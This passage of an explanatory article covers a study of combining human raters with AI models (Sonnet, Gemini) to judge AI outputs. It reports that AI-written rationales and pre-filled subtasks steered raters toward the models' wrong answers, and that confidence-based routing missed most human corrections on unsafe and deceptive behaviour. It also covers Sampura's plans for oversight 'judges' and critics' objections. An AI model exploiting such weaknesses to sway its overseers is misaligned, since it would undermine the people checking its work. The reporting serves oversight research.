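Raters often had the right answer in front of them. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of deception questions, and 16% of the time when choosing between two replies to a user. Both tasks had two possible answers, so guessing would have been right half the time.

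Difficult questions explain part of this. Unaided committees were right on only about 28% and 36% of the questions that Sonnet missed in those two data sets, as calculated from the published figures. But the candidates seem to have made the problem worse. Since raters saw them in random order and without confidence scores, they probably picked up Sonnet's preference from the wording of the rationales. For one question about a deceptive message, Sonnet argued for the wrong answer without hedging and introduced the right one with "one could argue". Two of the three raters who saw this chose the wrong answer, while all three unaided raters chose the right one.

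The subtasks often left raters little to contribute. Gemini had already answered 96% of the cultural questions and left no blanks in 86.5% of sessions. Raters therefore mostly reviewed Gemini's answers, although the method was meant to draw on their own knowledge.

Filled-in subtasks could also lead raters towards a conclusion. In one case, a user asked whether music can have bad effects on hormones, and raters had to choose the better of two similar replies. The first ended with a question about a film. Gemini filled in subtasks on whether the user had mentioned a film (no), whether the first reply contained an irrelevant reference (yes) and which reply was better overall (the second). All three raters who saw these subtasks chose the second reply, while the user and all three unaided raters preferred the first. The aided raters were not necessarily careless, because the display left out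 the earlier conversation, which may have mentioned the film.

Splitting a question can also produce errors the AI would not have made. One question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini's final answer was right, but the three raters started from different filled-in facts and each named a different wrong director.

### How strong the evidence is

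The comparison between helped and unaided raters is observational. The researchers collected the groups' judgements in separate studies between 23 July and 22 August 2026, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. Some groups were also small. For example, eleven people made all the unaided judgements about the household robot, about 175 each on average, so a few careful raters could have raised that group's score considerably.

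Differences in ability can't easily explain the main pattern, though. Helped raters did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong, whereas a less able group should do worse in both cases. The same pattern appeared with both methods, and we would expect it if people followed the AI more often. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

The study also cannot show which method was better. The researchers lacked the money to test both methods with both models, so they tested candidate answers only with Sonnet and subtasks only with Gemini. Any difference could therefore come from the model or the method.

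The advice raters saw also differed from the answers the researchers used to decide whether a model was right. On the factual and cultural questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped raters. This may explain much of the 26-point loss on factual questions, where raters given candidate answers were probably choosing among worse answers than Sonnet could find by searching. Better advice might have reduced that loss but would not necessarily have helped raters notice the remaining errors.

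Such a comparison can easily go wrong, and the researchers had to correct two mistakes in theirs. At first, the unaided committees had about seven judgements per factual question and the aided committees about three, which favoured the unaided committees enough to reverse the apparent effect of help. The answer-reading software also discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers to the cultural questions because of their format, but almost none of the answers from raters with subtasks. The researchers have not released the judgements, so others can't check for further problems.

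### Why routing did not find the errors

Routing had added 1.6 points to the AI's accuracy on Google DeepMind's fact-checks, and here it could in principle have added many more. Shi and colleagues tried three routing rules. One took whichever answer had the higher confidence, another used the human answer when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, and a third used both confidence scores to predict the human's and the AI's chances of being right.

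They tested 260 combinations of data sets, confidence measures, ways of adjusting confidence, and pairings of people with models. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better partner alone. The true figure may be slightly worse, because they picked the best rule after seeing the test results.

Routing did slightly better when all the test questions were pooled. Taking the more confident answer from Sonnet or unaided people scored 67.9%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for an ideal chooser. The average over the 260 configurations is a stricter test because it compares routing with whichever of the two, people or AI, did better on each data set. By either measure, routing missed most of the possible gain.

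Better calibration did not solve this, because confidence can be calibrated without revealing which answers are wrong. An AI that is right on 65% of questions and reports 65% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but a router can't use that confidence to tell which answers are more likely to be right. Routing needs *discrimination*, which means higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones.

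A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68, while the level of agreement within the human committees scored 0.64. Adjusting the confidence to match past accuracy largely preserves how the answers rank, so it can do little to improve discrimination. The adjusted confidence was well calibrated across all the data sets together, but within a single data set it still differed from actual accuracy by 14 to 18 points on average.

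People also did not consistently do better than Sonnet when its confidence was low, meaning that no more than three of its five attempts gave the same answer. When people and Sonnet disagreed on these low-confidence questions, people won 33 of the disagreements on cultural questions and Sonnet won 17. On reasoning puzzles, people won 11 and Sonnet won 17. Sending low-confidence questions to people would therefore improve results on the cultural questions but worsen them on the reasoning puzzles.

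On unsafe plans for the household robot, routing by agreement between the AI's answers missed 39 human corrections because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer five times. The researchers also had a language model read each question and decide who should answer it, using patterns that Xu and colleagues had found in other tasks. This did no better on average than using the AI alone. Both methods missed about 59% of the available human corrections on the three data sets about unsafe and deceptive behaviour, but only 3–4% on the other five.

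Helping raters first did not improve routing. Raters who used subtasks were more confident, so the router chose their answers more often, but the combination scored half a point lower than routing with unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance. Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence without a verdict, or asking for their answer before they see any advice, but tested neither.

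### Sampura's plans and their critics

Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) presents the nonprofit as a response to companies that use AI to oversee AI. The nonprofit's plans continue work that Jain and colleagues proposed at Google DeepMind in 2024. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has given or pledged it about $11 million.

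Sampura plans to concentrate for its first six months on what it calls judges, which are people, AIs or combinations of the two that assess whether an AI's behaviour is correct and in line with what people want. A public leaderboard will compare combined judges with people alone and AI alone. Sampura then intends to study how developers could use the best judges to train, evaluate and monitor their models. It also wants to improve the specifications that judges apply, because even a perfect judge can approve bad behaviour if its instructions are incomplete.

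Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, argues that the industry already relies too much on general benchmarks. She compares AI to medicine, where regulators approve a drug for a particular illness, dose and type of patient. The October study gives her argument some support, because the value of people and of help varied greatly between tasks, and routing patterns from earlier tasks did not carry over. Reporting separate results for each task, instead of a single overall ranking, would partly answer her criticism.

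Other critics ask how a leaderboard can score questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether an answer shows cultural bias. If researchers keep adjusting judges to raise their scores, the judges may do better on the leaderboard without getting better at oversight. Since better judges can help developers make models more capable as well as safer, the work may not favour safety as much as Sampura hopes.

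Another objection is that AI may learn to predict human values so well that developers need people much less. Jain and colleagues said in reply to an earlier version of this argument that they take the possibility seriously, but they still disagreed with their critic. Jain and his co-founder Joshua Jacob also accept that AI may turn out to be the best judge of AI, but they don't want to assume so from the start.

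Stronger models will make the opportunity harder to find, since it can never exceed the share of questions that the AI gets wrong:

opportunity = AI's error rate × people's accuracy on those errors

Sonnet got 34.7% of the questions wrong and people caught 36.7% of those errors, so the opportunity is 12.7%. If an AI were right on 95% of the same questions and people still caught 36.7% of its errors, the opportunity would be 1.8%. People might catch a smaller share, though, because the errors that remain may be the ones they find hardest to see. Giving Sampura's questions to newer models could test this.
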